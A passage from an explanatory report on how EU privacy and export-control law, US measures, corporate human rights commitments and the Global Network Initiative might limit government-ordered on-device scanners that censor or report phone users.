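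The EU's ePrivacy rules generally require consent before anyone reads information stored on a person's device, unless a service the person requested strictly needs it. This seems to rule out a background scan that nobody asked for. But governments can make exceptions to both laws for security and criminal investigations, provided the exceptions are necessary and proportionate, as the human rights test also requires. Both laws may also change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes amendments to them that the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

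### Whether an update counts as an export

A vendor's home country could also use export controls to keep surveillance tools from reaching repressive governments. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses, covers "cyber-surveillance items". These are products specially designed to monitor people covertly by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunications systems. Even if a product isn't on the control list, its exporter needs a licence once the authorities warn the exporter that it may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that discovers such a use through its own checks must tell the authorities.

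Sending software abroad electronically counts as an export under this regulation, and so does making it available for download there. A policy file is not exempt merely because it is five bytes long and nobody ships it in a box. The difficult question is whether it is "specially designed" for covert surveillance:

- An ordinary nudity classifier isn't, even if somebody could misuse it.
- A model built to recognise Uyghur faces and secretly report them probably is.
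- A file that adds "protest banners" to a general-purpose model's categories and changes the action from "block" to "report" could go either way. Its only purpose is surveillance, but it does nothing without an ordinary consumer product.
- A file that only blocks protest banners collects nothing about anyone, so it would be hard to call it surveillance.

No public decision appears to address a file of the third kind. Vendors could also avoid the question by having a local company write the file and send it from a local server, so nothing would leave the EU. The filter reported on Chinese iPhones apparently comes from a local company.

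The United States, where Apple and Google are based, has mostly applied its export controls to particular buyers. In October 2019 it added Hikvision, Dahua and Megvii to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, because of their role in the repression in Xinjiang. The listing made it harder for these companies to buy American technology, but it did not regulate what an American phone maker sends to its own customers.

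### What companies have promised

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under these principles, companies should look for ways their products could contribute to abuses, try to prevent them and help to remedy any harm. If local law conflicts with human rights, a company should respect those rights as far as it can. The principles are not a treaty, and no international body checks whether companies follow them or fines those that don't.

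Apple's human rights policy, published in 2020, follows the same principles. Apple promises to follow the higher standard where national law and international standards differ, but to obey national law where the two conflict, while trying to respect the principles behind the international standards. The commitment is weak in the cases that matter most here, because an order to censor peaceful speech creates such a conflict.

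Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Yahoo had earlier given the Chinese authorities information that helped convict the journalist Shi Tao, who was sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005. GNI members promise to interpret government demands narrowly, ask for their legal basis and challenge those that appear unlawful, and GNI has outsiders check whether they do.

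Independent assessors periodically review how each company has handled such demands. The GNI's board, which includes company representatives, then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort. The assessors examine decisions and procedures, and would not normally compare phones to look for a scanner. A secrecy law could also prevent a company from showing them the order that required one.

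Google and Microsoft, which make Android and Windows, were still members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2025, but Apple, Samsung and Xiaomi were not. The GNI therefore did not assess how the makers of most of the world's phones responded to governments, even though many of those phones ran Google's software.

### When the same state orders the change and writes the law

A European who objects to a scanner can ask a court to apply a law that the government doesn't fully control. In China, the state that requires a filter also writes the law, supervises the regulator and controls the courts, so any effective limit has to come from outside, through the vendor's home country, foreign courts or customers.

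Companies' home countries already restrict some cooperation with foreign governments. A 1986 American law generally bars communications providers from giving the contents of messages directly to a foreign government, unless the United States has an agreement with that government, as it does with Britain's. Congress could similarly bar vendors from sending updates that report people for peaceful speech. A vendor could then tell a foreign official that complying would be a crime at home. But the official could respond by banning the vendor's phones, and the existing law is less useful where a local company holds the data, as a state-owned company does for Apple's customers in China.

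Lawsuits are slower and less certain. Shi Tao and another jailed dissident sued Yahoo in California in 2007, but the company settled that year, so the court never ruled on whether Yahoo was liable. Someone jailed because of a secret update would also have to discover that their phone had reported them before they could sue.

Customers can put pressure on vendors without going to court by refusing to buy their phones. After Lithuania's report on Xiaomi in 2021, the country's deputy defence minister advised people not to buy Chinese phones. This pressure can reduce a vendor's sales abroad, but only if someone exposes the software. It is weaker inside China, where the other major brands need the same government's approval for their AI.

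Governments subject to such outside limits can object on grounds of sovereignty. If the United States decided what phones in India or Brazil could detect, people there would live under rules made by politicians they can't vote out. It could also use the same power over Apple and Google for its own ends. Even democracies disagree about speech. Germany bans Nazi symbols in most public settings, while American law generally protects their display, so a German filter for them would look like censorship by American standards. A poorer country may reasonably doubt that its rules would be tolerated as readily as Germany's.

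Most governments have themselves accepted human rights limits. Russia and India have ratified the UN covenant that protects privacy and free expression. China signed it in 1998 but had not ratified it as of 2025. A home country that forbids its companies to assist with repression withholds only those companies' help. The other government can still write its own laws and build its own software, as Russia did with Max.

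The sovereignty argument is strongest for open restrictions that a country's voters can change and its courts can review. It is much weaker for a secret order to report peaceful critics, because the people affected have had no chance to accept or reject it. Companies' home countries could largely respect sovereignty by forbidding only updates that report people for peaceful speech, belief or identity. This ban would not affect German law, but it would also permit the filter reportedly used on Chinese iPhones, because nobody has shown that it reports anyone.
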